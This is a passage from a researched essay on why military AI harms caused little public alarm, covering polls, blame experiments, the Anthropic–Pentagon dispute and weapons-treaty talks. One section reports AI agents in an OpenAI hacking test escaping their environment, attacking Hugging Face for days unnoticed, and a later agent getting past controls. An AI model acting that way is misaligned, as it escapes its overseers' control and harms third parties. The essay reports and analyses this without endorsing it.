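The Nigerian scenario also shows how much prompting matters. When the researchers asked people to explain their choice in their own words, hardly anyone mentioned accountability. But when they asked another 1,037 Americans directly, 57 percent said an autonomous drone would make it harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths. That belief had no detectable effect on which drone people chose.

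The Ipsos polls may have the same problem. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 66 percent of opponents thought the weapons would cross a moral line, 53 percent thought they would be unaccountable and 42 percent feared technical failures. These figures add up to 161 percent, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason. People may sincerely agree with a concern they would never have thought of themselves.

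People mentioned a fear of mistakes more readily. Most of those who had read nothing about risk and preferred the piloted drone wrote that a human would be better at telling civilians from fighters, or gave a similar reason. But they had been asked about two drones, and a stricter test would ask people what worries them about AI without mentioning weapons.

For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 American adults answering open questions about AI aloud between 23 March and 3 April 2026. The firm found widespread concern about AI, but a single poll taken a month after the Minab strike can't show that the strike caused any of it. By contrast, Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) asked people how concerned they were about each item on a list, including weapons that fire without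 human involvement, so its results show how people rank worries that somebody else chose.

Many people can disapprove of military AI without being very alarmed by it, partly because most have no daily contact with it and opposing it in a poll does not commit them to anything. Many also oppose it only conditionally. Someone who would rather nobody built autonomous weapons, but wants his own country to have them if China does, counts as an opponent or a supporter depending on what the poll asks.

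People may also already expect these weapons to make mistakes. A separate sample of 300 Americans estimated, on average, that an autonomous drone had about a 55 percent risk of misidentifying its target, compared with about 37 percent for a piloted drone. Suppose someone holds the 55 percent estimate as firmly as if they had watched 20 strikes and seen 11 misidentify the target. One more failure would raise their estimate only to 12 in 21, or 57 percent. If they had seen only one failure in 20, another would nearly double their estimate, from 5 to 9.5 percent. Someone who already expects autonomous weapons to fail often therefore has little reason to change their mind when one is reported to have killed the wrong people.

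### Whom people blame

An accident can turn people against AI only if they hold the AI at least partly responsible. People are willing to blame machines, but usually less than they blame the humans involved.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) gave 145 people short descriptions of accidents, such as one in which a machine at a car plant drove a metal rod into a worker's shoulder. Calling the machine an "autonomous robot" raised the blame it received by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, with the rest of the description unchanged. The label didn't reduce the blame given to the manager responsible for safety.

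Their third experiment is more relevant to war. In it, 282 participants read about a humanoid military robot that fired its machine gun during a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. The circumstances were unclear, and a civilian girl later died of her wounds. Half the participants read that the robot was highly sophisticated, and the other half read that it was less sophisticated.

| Average blame, from 1 to 7 | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
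|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |

The sophisticated robot received more blame (an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, which is fairly small), but the officer and operator received no less. This is evidence against the fear that autonomy lets commanders escape blame, at least from the public. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found more of a trade-off. In their scenarios, which included military decisions, blaming either the human or the machine reduced the blame for the other, and blame depended on which of them had broken a norm. Dawtry and Callan's data weakly show the same trade-off, since participants who blamed the robot more tended to blame the officer slightly less.

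People can also blame an AI system more than its user. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more harshly than the user on every measure, including blame. Nobody in the story had asked for a crime, whereas in the robot raid an officer had ordered an armed machine into a building.

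Research on how people blame self-driving cars gives mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human had both made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. It also describes the "moral crumple zone", anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for cases where the nearest human operator is blamed for a system they barely controlled.

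Blame for one machine might still spread to AI in general. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) is subtitled "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". If the same is true of weapons, a single bad accident could damage the reputation of systems that have nothing to do with war. But people may put drones and chatbots in different categories, and none of the military experiments tested whether blame spreads from one to the other.

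### Own soldiers and foreign civilians

None of these experiments tested an accident whose victims were the respondents' own soldiers, so we can only predict the reaction indirectly. Horowitz found that people accept autonomous weapons more readily when the weapons protect their troops. An accident that killed those troops would weaken one of the best arguments for the weapons, so opposition should rise, perhaps most among soldiers and their families. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, both groups were already more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed.

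An army would have a strong reply if the weapon saved more soldiers than it killed, for example if a fleet of ground robots spared 50 soldiers in a year and killed two by mistake. Most respondents in the Nigerian scenario switched to the autonomous drone when it modestly reduced the risk to foreign civilians, and they would presumably care at least as much about reducing the risk to their own troops. After the two deaths, many might ask for a better robot and the officer's dismissal without turning against autonomous weapons.

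The raid with the humanoid robot is the closest test of how people would react to an accident that kills foreign civilians, and it suggests that they would mostly blame the officer and the operator. The government could argue that human pilots also kill civilians, and the evidence on relative risk suggests that many people would be receptive. If the weapon belonged to a rival, news of the accident might even increase support for building similar ones, because it would show that the rival already had them. Gallup's respondents became more supportive when asked merely to suppose that this was the case.

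These predictions come from people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who spent a few minutes considering an invented event. After a real accident, people see names, photographs and grieving families, and politicians argue about it for months. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 836 of their respondents again a month later, but they asked about human dignity, not whether respondents had thought about autonomous weapons since. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukraine, where people live under drones and the dead of Zaporizhzhia are compatriots rather than foreign civilians.

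## Why have these harms caused so little alarm about AI?

These harms probably caused little alarm about AI because people could see each one as an act of war that somebody had ordered, and they blamed governments and commanders. That explanation fits Gaza, Minab and Zaporizhzhia better than secrecy or doubts about the technology do. But all three involved both a war and an order, and there are too few cases to tell which mattered more.

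### How much alarm was there?

Some people were alarmed about military AI. Campaigners have pressed for a ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have voted for resolutions on these weapons, and a growing number of states support negotiating a treaty, according to Small Wars Journal. Democrats in Congress asked whether AI had picked out the school in Minab. Technology workers have also objected, sometimes successfully. In 2018 many Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Google then declined to renew the contract and pledged not to use AI in weapons.

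Much of this activity didn't begin with an incident. The campaign for a ban started before any of the drone attacks in Libya and Ukraine, and the Google employees were protesting a contract.

There is much less evidence of alarm among the wider public. Every month the polling company Gallup asks American adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words. According to Gallup (2026), "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI, was at 1 percent in April and below half a percent in the other six months from January to July. "War in the Middle East" rose from under half a percent in February to 8 percent in April. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the answers, also has no figure above 1 percent for technology in August or September.

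People can care about an issue without naming it in answer to Gallup's question. The environment, including climate change, also got no more than 1 percent in any of those seven months, and few people would conclude that Americans don't care about it. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may have answered "unemployment". With about 1,200 respondents in July and a margin of error of four points, the poll also can't detect small changes. When Slingshot Strategies asked Americans to talk about AI specifically, it found plenty of concern. Gallup's figures do show that many people thought of the war with Iran unprompted, while very few thought of AI.

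### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most visible popular reaction to military AI in 2026 followed a contract dispute in which nobody was hurt. The US military already used Anthropic's model Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

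Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, while his main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is not reliable enough. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical too. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on making them reliable. Some evidence supports his worry about reliability. Military Times reports that an experimental Air Force targeting system was about 25 percent accurate in real conditions in 2021 while rating its own confidence at 90 percent, though that was older software of a different kind.

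The Pentagon said publicly that it did not intend to take humans out of targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides may therefore have disagreed mainly about what "autonomous" means. The Pentagon also had a practical argument, since officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

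On Friday 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the US usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal kept the same two prohibitions.

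Over the weekend Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, and users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775 percent that Saturday (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and the Instagram account "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders not to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Employees also backed Anthropic in a court filing, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy (Fortune, 2026).

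It is hard to say how much of this was fear of autonomous weapons. Switching apps is free, and Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after its Super Bowl advertisements. Some who switched were angry about surveillance, Trump, or Altman signing a deal hours after supporting a rival's stand. In an ITIF poll taken two days before the designation, 47 percent of Americans called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 29 percent called it necessary for national security, but the question was more about the government's power than about weapons.

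American missiles hit the school in Minab on the Saturday of that weekend. Nobody had yet reported what part AI might have played, and the protest messages that reporters described were about the contract. Still, the contract dispute gave Americans one company to reward, another to punish, and a way to do both in a minute, while they had no similar way to respond to the bombing of a school.

The courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the government was retaliating. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled one designation unlawful. She wrote that the government acted to make a public example of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under another statute. It found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation. Anthropic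 has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### An AI incident that killed nobody

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. Hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. They used a flaw in another company's software that was not publicly known. The attack went on for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on risks from AI, calls this the first known case of a company losing control of its AI systems so badly that they did things that would be a serious felony for a human.

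The reaction was quick. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. On 22 July, Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the incident would finally lead to regulation. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. OpenAI said in August it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it paused more training in September after another agent got past its controls.

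In September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. CyberScoop quotes him as saying it would cover the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, sent OpenAI his own questions about earlier containment failures, according to TechSpot.

Hawley was reasoning from a limited harm to a much larger future one, which is what a warning shot is supposed to make people do. The letters to the Pentagon about Minab were about one strike and the systems behind it. But even the Hugging Face attack didn't cause mass alarm. It made no visible difference to the answers Gallup got in August and September, and 80,000 Hours thinks it still hasn't had the attention it deserves. The attack differed from the military cases mainly in how officials and the AI industry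 responded.

### Testing the explanations

Secrecy is an obvious possible explanation. If it were the main one, there should be more alarm about AI where the facts came out quickly. The drone cases fit, since the public didn't hear about the test near Chasiv Yar for two years, or about the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone for seven weeks. Minab fits less well, because it was world news at once and lawmakers asked about AI within two weeks. Secrecy may still matter there in a narrower way, because the Pentagon hasn't published what Maven did. If its report blames the software and few people react, that will be strong evidence against this explanation.

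Expert disputes over whether a machine really decided anything probably also made the Libya story less alarming, but such disputes don't always prevent alarm. The Hugging Face attack alarmed officials even though experts raised similar doubts about it. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer security specialist Alan Woodward told Scientific American. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed neglected engineering practices. She said talk of rogue machines suited OpenAI because it shifted responsibility away from the company and made its models look powerful. In Gaza, nobody doubted that the Gospel proposed targets, yet this caused no lasting alarm about AI.

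Humans formally approved the strikes in Gaza and Minab, which gave people someone other than the software to blame. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that the technology was problematic but that its use came down to "human decisions". Karen Gibson, a retired general who directed intelligence at US Central Command, said weeks after Minab that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", however autonomous the weapon.

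If AI escapes blame because a human approved the target, attacks without that approval should cause more alarm. In Zaporizhzhia, if the investigators are right, nobody approved the specific object that the drone targeted. Even so, the UN's human rights chief called only for a ban on such weapons. People had still launched the drone at a city to blow something up, and the public may care more about whether anyone ordered an attack than about who approved the exact target.

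A related explanation is that the weapons mostly did what their owners wanted. If so, people should be more alarmed when a machine does something nobody asked for. The false 2023 story about a drone that turned on its operator supports this explanation, because it spread around the world even though nobody had died. The Patriot accidents are evidence against it, since nobody wanted them and they caused no wider fear of AI. However, few people in 2003 would have described the Patriot system as AI.

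Loyalty explains the lack of alarm about AI better than distance from the victims does. If distance were the cause, alarm should be greatest near the harm, but in Zaporizhzhia the city put up netting and its acting mayor blamed Russia. Being close to the victims seems to make people angrier at the attacker rather than afraid of the attacker's software. The evidence for loyalty is that the letters about Minab came from Democrats during a Republican president's war, and that people protested over Gaza largely because they opposed what Israel was doing there.

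Some deaths get little attention because there are so many others. By late April 2024 Israel had killed more than 34,000 Palestinians in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. The number of other deaths may also help to explain why hardly anyone abroad noticed the July attack in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three people during a campaign of strikes on petrol stations. But it doesn't explain why Minab caused so little alarm about AI. Minab stood out more than any other incident, and people mourned the children and argued about the war.

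The weapons' military value explains governments' lack of alarm better than the public's. Those who depend on such weapons have the least reason to be alarmed by them. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that his company supports "using the human element less and less". The Pentagon extended Maven to every branch of the armed forces within weeks of the Minab strike. But most people own no drones and disapprove of autonomous weapons in polls, and they also gave the subject little thought. Commercial value also did not keep officials from worrying about OpenAI's agents. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington a week after the disclosure to press for a speedy rollout of the model that had just taken part in the hack.

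The incidents most like fiction are the ones that spread, so the lack of alarm probably isn't because decades of films about killer robots, and years of campaigning against them, made the news feel old. Newport, a computer scientist who collected early reactions to the Hugging Face attack, quotes the Associated Press joking that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us". Fiction may instead dull alarm by setting a standard that real incidents don't meet. A reader of the Lavender investigation who expected something like the Terminator could reasonably conclude that Lavender was too different to count.

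### The cases compared

The table compares the cases with the five conditions for alarm about AI. The entries are judgments, and some are close calls.

| Case | Did it become known? | Was AI's part established? | Did people see a failure or a wrong? | Did the audience feel concerned? | What did people demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | After about a year | No | Some did, if the story was true | Mostly specialists | Rules on autonomous weapons, as before |
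| Chasiv Yar | After about two years | Mainly on one man's word | Rarely, since the drones reportedly hit soldiers | Mostly specialists | Clearer limits on autonomy |
| Zaporizhzhia | The strike at once, the software after seven weeks | Probably, though the code isn't public | Yes, by Russia | Ukrainians and UN officials | A ban on a kind of weapon |
| Gaza | Lavender after about six months | Largely | Yes, by Israel | Yes, mostly about the war | An end to military contracts |
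| Minab | At once | Only partly | Yes, by the United States | Yes, mostly about the war | An explanation of the strike |
| Patriot and *Gettysburg* accidents | Quickly | Yes, but it was older automation | Yes, by crews and equipment | Armed forces and families | Repairs, training and discipline |
| Hugging Face | Within days | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI and its agents | Officials and the AI industry | Answers about AI itself |

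Gaza nearly meets all five conditions but hasn't caused lasting alarm about AI, which suggests that the list is incomplete. The third condition, whether people saw a failure or a wrong, should also cover whose failure or wrong they thought it was. Most critics of the bombing of Gaza had no doubt that it was wrong, and they held Israel responsible. Learning more about Lavender gave them another reason to condemn the war and made some angry with Google and Microsoft, but it didn't have to change what they thought an AI system might do by itself.

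The last column also shows how often a demand was about something narrower than AI.

### Loss of control or number of deaths?

The strike on Minab killed 157 people by the UN mission's count. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, yet it led a senator to investigate existential risk, so the number of deaths doesn't determine how worried officials become about AI. Apparent loss of control may be what worries them, especially since the false drone story of 2023 also involved it and spread widely. When an AI system attacks someone against its makers' wishes, people have reason to ask what a more capable one would do, whereas when an army uses AI to help bomb a school, they have questions about the army first.

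The comparison is limited evidence, however, because the two cases differ in many other ways. OpenAI is an American company, Congress can question its chief executive, and its customers can leave. The fight over Anthropic's contract suggests that these differences matter a good deal, since it caused a consumer protest even though it involved no deaths and no loss of control.

Investigators also had far more to publish about the attack OpenAI disclosed than about the Minab strike. By 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure, the research groups METR and Redwood had released independent assessments of the attack. Rep. Casar's office still complained that OpenAI had not released the agents' logs, but the public knew a great deal about what the agents had done. The Pentagon had released no findings on Minab nine months after the strike.

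The Hugging Face attack also involved no enemy to blame and no war effort to defend. This affected which parties responded more than how quickly they did. House members wrote to the Pentagon 12 days after Minab and to OpenAI 10 days after it disclosed the attack. The letters after Minab came from Democrats, who were in the minority and had little power beyond asking questions. After the Hugging Face attack, a Republican subcommittee chairman joined in, and he could open an investigation. Some of the difference between a letter and an inquiry may therefore be due to whether the members asking were in the majority party.

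Hawley's investigation began nearly seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when other things were also frightening people in Washington. A former Anthropic researcher had just said that leading AI companies know AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) also linked the investigation to public warnings from researchers. Those warnings may have done as much as the hack to bring existential risk into the investigation. Some of the alarm in July was also about hacking. When Axios called the attack a warning shot, it meant that utilities, hospitals and financial firms would have to defend themselves against more capable AI.

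The training pauses are even weaker evidence about the public. OpenAI could stop its own training at any time, and it had good reason to fear a repeat. An army at war that stops using its targeting software may lose an advantage over an enemy that keeps using its own.

Two explanations still look good. One is that people are less likely to fear AI when a person ordered the attack, and the other is that they are less likely to fear it when there is a wartime enemy to blame instead. These cases can't separate the two explanations, because Gaza, Minab and Zaporizhzhia involved both a human order and a wartime enemy, while the Hugging Face attack involved neither.

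Zaporizhzhia comes closest to helping us choose between these explanations, because the software there seems to have made more of the final choice than in Gaza or Minab, and people still blamed Russia. This suggests that having an enemy to blame may matter. The friendly-fire accidents suggest the opposite, because AI drew little attention even though nobody had wanted to attack an ally and no enemy had fired the missile. But those accidents may be too old, or too unlike what people now call AI, to settle the matter. Doubts about autonomy and the familiarity of killer robots are the weakest explanations, because both were present in the Hugging Face case and officials still took it seriously.

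## Which weapons incidents have led to new rules?

Fallout from a nuclear test in 1954, two crashes of nuclear-armed bombers in the 1960s and years of landmine injuries all helped bring about new rules. The armed forces that accepted those rules could mostly do without what they gave up. Countries banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, so a rule doesn't always need an incident. No incident involving an autonomous weapon has yet led to a binding international rule.

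All four older cases resulted in new rules, so they can show how an incident leads to a rule but not how often that happens.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had expected a yield of about six megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the area American authorities had told ships to avoid. All 23 crew members got radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

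A month after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. By the summer of 1955 about 30 million Japanese had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In the United States the chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures, and researchers in St Louis found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's milk teeth.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still took more than nine years to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in August 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had given their leaders a separate reason to want an agreement. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. This exception got round a long dispute over inspections, because underground tests were the hardest to detect from abroad. It also meant that the treaty did little to restrict their weapons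 programmes, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing.

Bravo comes closer than the other cases to being a warning shot, because what happened to one boat's crew made people far away worry about their own children and about nuclear war. But the treaty dealt mainly with the fallout, and the superpowers' combined arsenals kept growing for another two decades.

### Two crashes and the end of airborne alert

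In the 1960s the US Air Force kept some bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole fleet on the ground. On 17 January 1966 one of these bombers collided with the tanker refuelling it above Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven of the 11 airmen died. None of the four bombs caused a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the village and its fields. The US Navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea.

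Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a cabin fire forced the crew of another armed bomber to bail out near Thule air base in Greenland. One man died, and the wreck contaminated the sea ice. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which officially allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory. Within days the United States stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert.

Campaigners had little to do with ending the bomber flights. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had already tried to end them after Palomares, partly because of their cost, but his generals objected and the two sides settled on fewer flights. By 1968 the United States also had missiles in silos and submarines that could survive a first strike, so it lost little by keeping the bombers on the ground. It could do this without any other country's agreement, just as the US Navy could repair Aegis on its own after the *Gettysburg* shot down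 a friendly jet.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

Alarm about landmines grew as injuries accumulated, and no single incident started it. By the early 1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, many of them civilians in countries where the fighting had stopped. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992.

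Governments first tried to deal with mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but in May 1996 they could agree only on tighter restrictions. That October, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW, where no country would have a veto. In December 1997, five years after the campaign for a ban began, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

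Many officers thought anti-personnel mines had limited military value, and several retired American generals said publicly that the United States could do without them. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they might need mines to defend their borders and left the treaty.

The ban on blinding lasers was adopted without a comparable number of victims. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, and the Red Cross brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study the weapons. In 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised American laser programmes, while a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale. The CCW's parties adopted a ban by consensus that October. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Armies also had an interest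 in protecting their own soldiers' eyes.

| Case | Time until the rule | Organised advocates | Military cost | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo and the test ban | Over nine years | Scientists, peace groups and some governments | Low, since tests could continue underground | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Palomares, Thule and airborne alert | Two years after the first crash, days after the second | Few outside government | Low, since missiles could retaliate | The cost of the flights |
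| Landmines | Five years from the start of the campaign, decades from the first injuries | A large international campaign and the Red Cross | Moderate, and higher for countries that fear invasion | Canada's decision to negotiate elsewhere |
| Blinding lasers | Nine years from the first proposal, with no major incident | The Red Cross, Sweden and Human Rights Watch | Low, since other lasers stayed legal | Armies' fear for their own soldiers |

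### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 mainly in a group of governmental experts. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block new measures, as Khaama Press explains. If they do agree on a protocol, it binds only the countries that later accept it.

The consensus rule's one advantage is that it gives the countries that make the weapons a reason to keep taking part in the talks. In September 2026 Singapore's delegate argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if countries with significant autonomous weapons stayed outside it. Human rights groups are more critical of the rule. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes the organisation's Verity Coyle, who said some states had been "weaponizing" consensus against meaningful progress.

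In 2023 the parties gave the experts a mandate to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so the parties put off their main disagreement. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) called the mandate "a long-winded way of saying that the Group will continue to gather ideas".

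After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted their text on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that session. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, a description that the United States said had long eluded the group. It confirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons and requires "control and human judgment" in their use. It also lists ways to reduce risks and says that people remain accountable for what the weapons do.

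To reach consensus, the group removed much of what supporters of a treaty cared about. Brazil complained that requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability had been cut after appearing in every earlier version. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a person must authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Under such a rule, a drone that failed to find launchers in one wood could not switch to looking for lorries in the next without a person's approval. The text also lacks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC has sought since 2021. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had proposed many of the changes at the last minute.

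Most speakers still thought the text was a good enough start. The ICRC told the meeting that the experts' mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that the only sensible next step was to negotiate a treaty.

### The UN vote and the November conference

A majority in the UN General Assembly can pass a resolution, but no one is obliged to follow it. The Assembly's resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a new resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews.

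The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, led by Brazil, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. The campaign Stop Killer Robots estimates that only about a dozen states oppose such a treaty (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

The United States offered five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by the Bulgarian news site Vesti from Newsweek, it argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It said governments could adopt voluntary rules faster and update them as the technology changed. It also claimed that weapons with suitable autonomous functions can pose less risk to civilians than weapons without them.

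Russia's position was harder. In September its delegate had said that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, though at the preparatory meeting in September it had said only that it was ready to continue the discussion under any mandate the parties chose. Britain, Germany and France wanted negotiations but had not decided beforehand whether the result should be binding, according to Moise's *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva* (2026).

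On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state supported the demand. Much of the week's work then took place in closed informal meetings. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, hinted that others were hiding behind Russia, saying "Nobody's innocent," according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

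The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. That deadline is closer to the chair's proposal than to the five years the United States had proposed, but the chair had also wanted a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

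Supporters of a treaty have two ways around the veto. They could negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did over landmines, and some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to do this. They could also use Article 8 of the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree to a written proposal, a negotiating conference must follow. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Some may still be unwilling to negotiate without the major military powers. South Africa, for example, supports negotiations but warned in September against moving them out of the convention.

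### Did actual incidents move any state?

Incidents had little visible effect on governments' positions. At the preparatory meeting in September, two weeks after the disclosure about the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, delegates from more than 20 countries spoke about autonomous weapons, but none named an actual incident. Ireland came closest, saying that armies were increasingly using such systems on the battlefield. Diplomats may have avoided examples because naming one would have meant accusing another country in the room. Much of the November conference was closed to the public, so they may have discussed incidents there.

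People outside the negotiations were more willing to give examples. The Stop Killer Robots brief linked autonomous weapons to Ukraine, and it linked military AI more broadly to harm in Iran and Gaza. After the conference, Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) discussed the result alongside a UN report that attributed more than 80 percent of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes, including some by semi-autonomous drones.

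Stop Killer Robots said in August that 130 countries wanted a binding instrument, and it gave the same figure in November, after the news about Zaporizhzhia. The October vote doesn't show a shift in support either, because the First Committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons had already won 164 votes in 2023. Since most countries were already in favour, incidents could matter mainly by persuading the dozen or so opponents. The United States had wanted five years for work on an instrument and accepted two, but nobody has linked that concession to an incident.

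The facts were also in dispute. As the conference opened, experts told the German news agency DPA there was no evidence yet that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The investigators of the Zaporizhzhia drone would probably disagree. In its working paper, the United States treated armies' experience with autonomy as a reason not to restrict it. A government that sees these weapons as a way to protect civilians may not see another battlefield report as a reason to ban them.

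### The Pentagon's own rule

The United States already has a national rule, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles from sudden attack are exempt from these reviews. The deputy defence secretary can also waive them when the military need is urgent.

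US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 aims partly to reduce the chance of unintended engagements, a term that fits the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. But the directive first appeared nine years later, in 2012, and names no accident, so it is weak evidence that an incident produced a rule. It also doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon.

The president's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Because the directive is a department policy, the government can loosen it without a vote in Congress.

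### Soares's case against waiting for a warning shot

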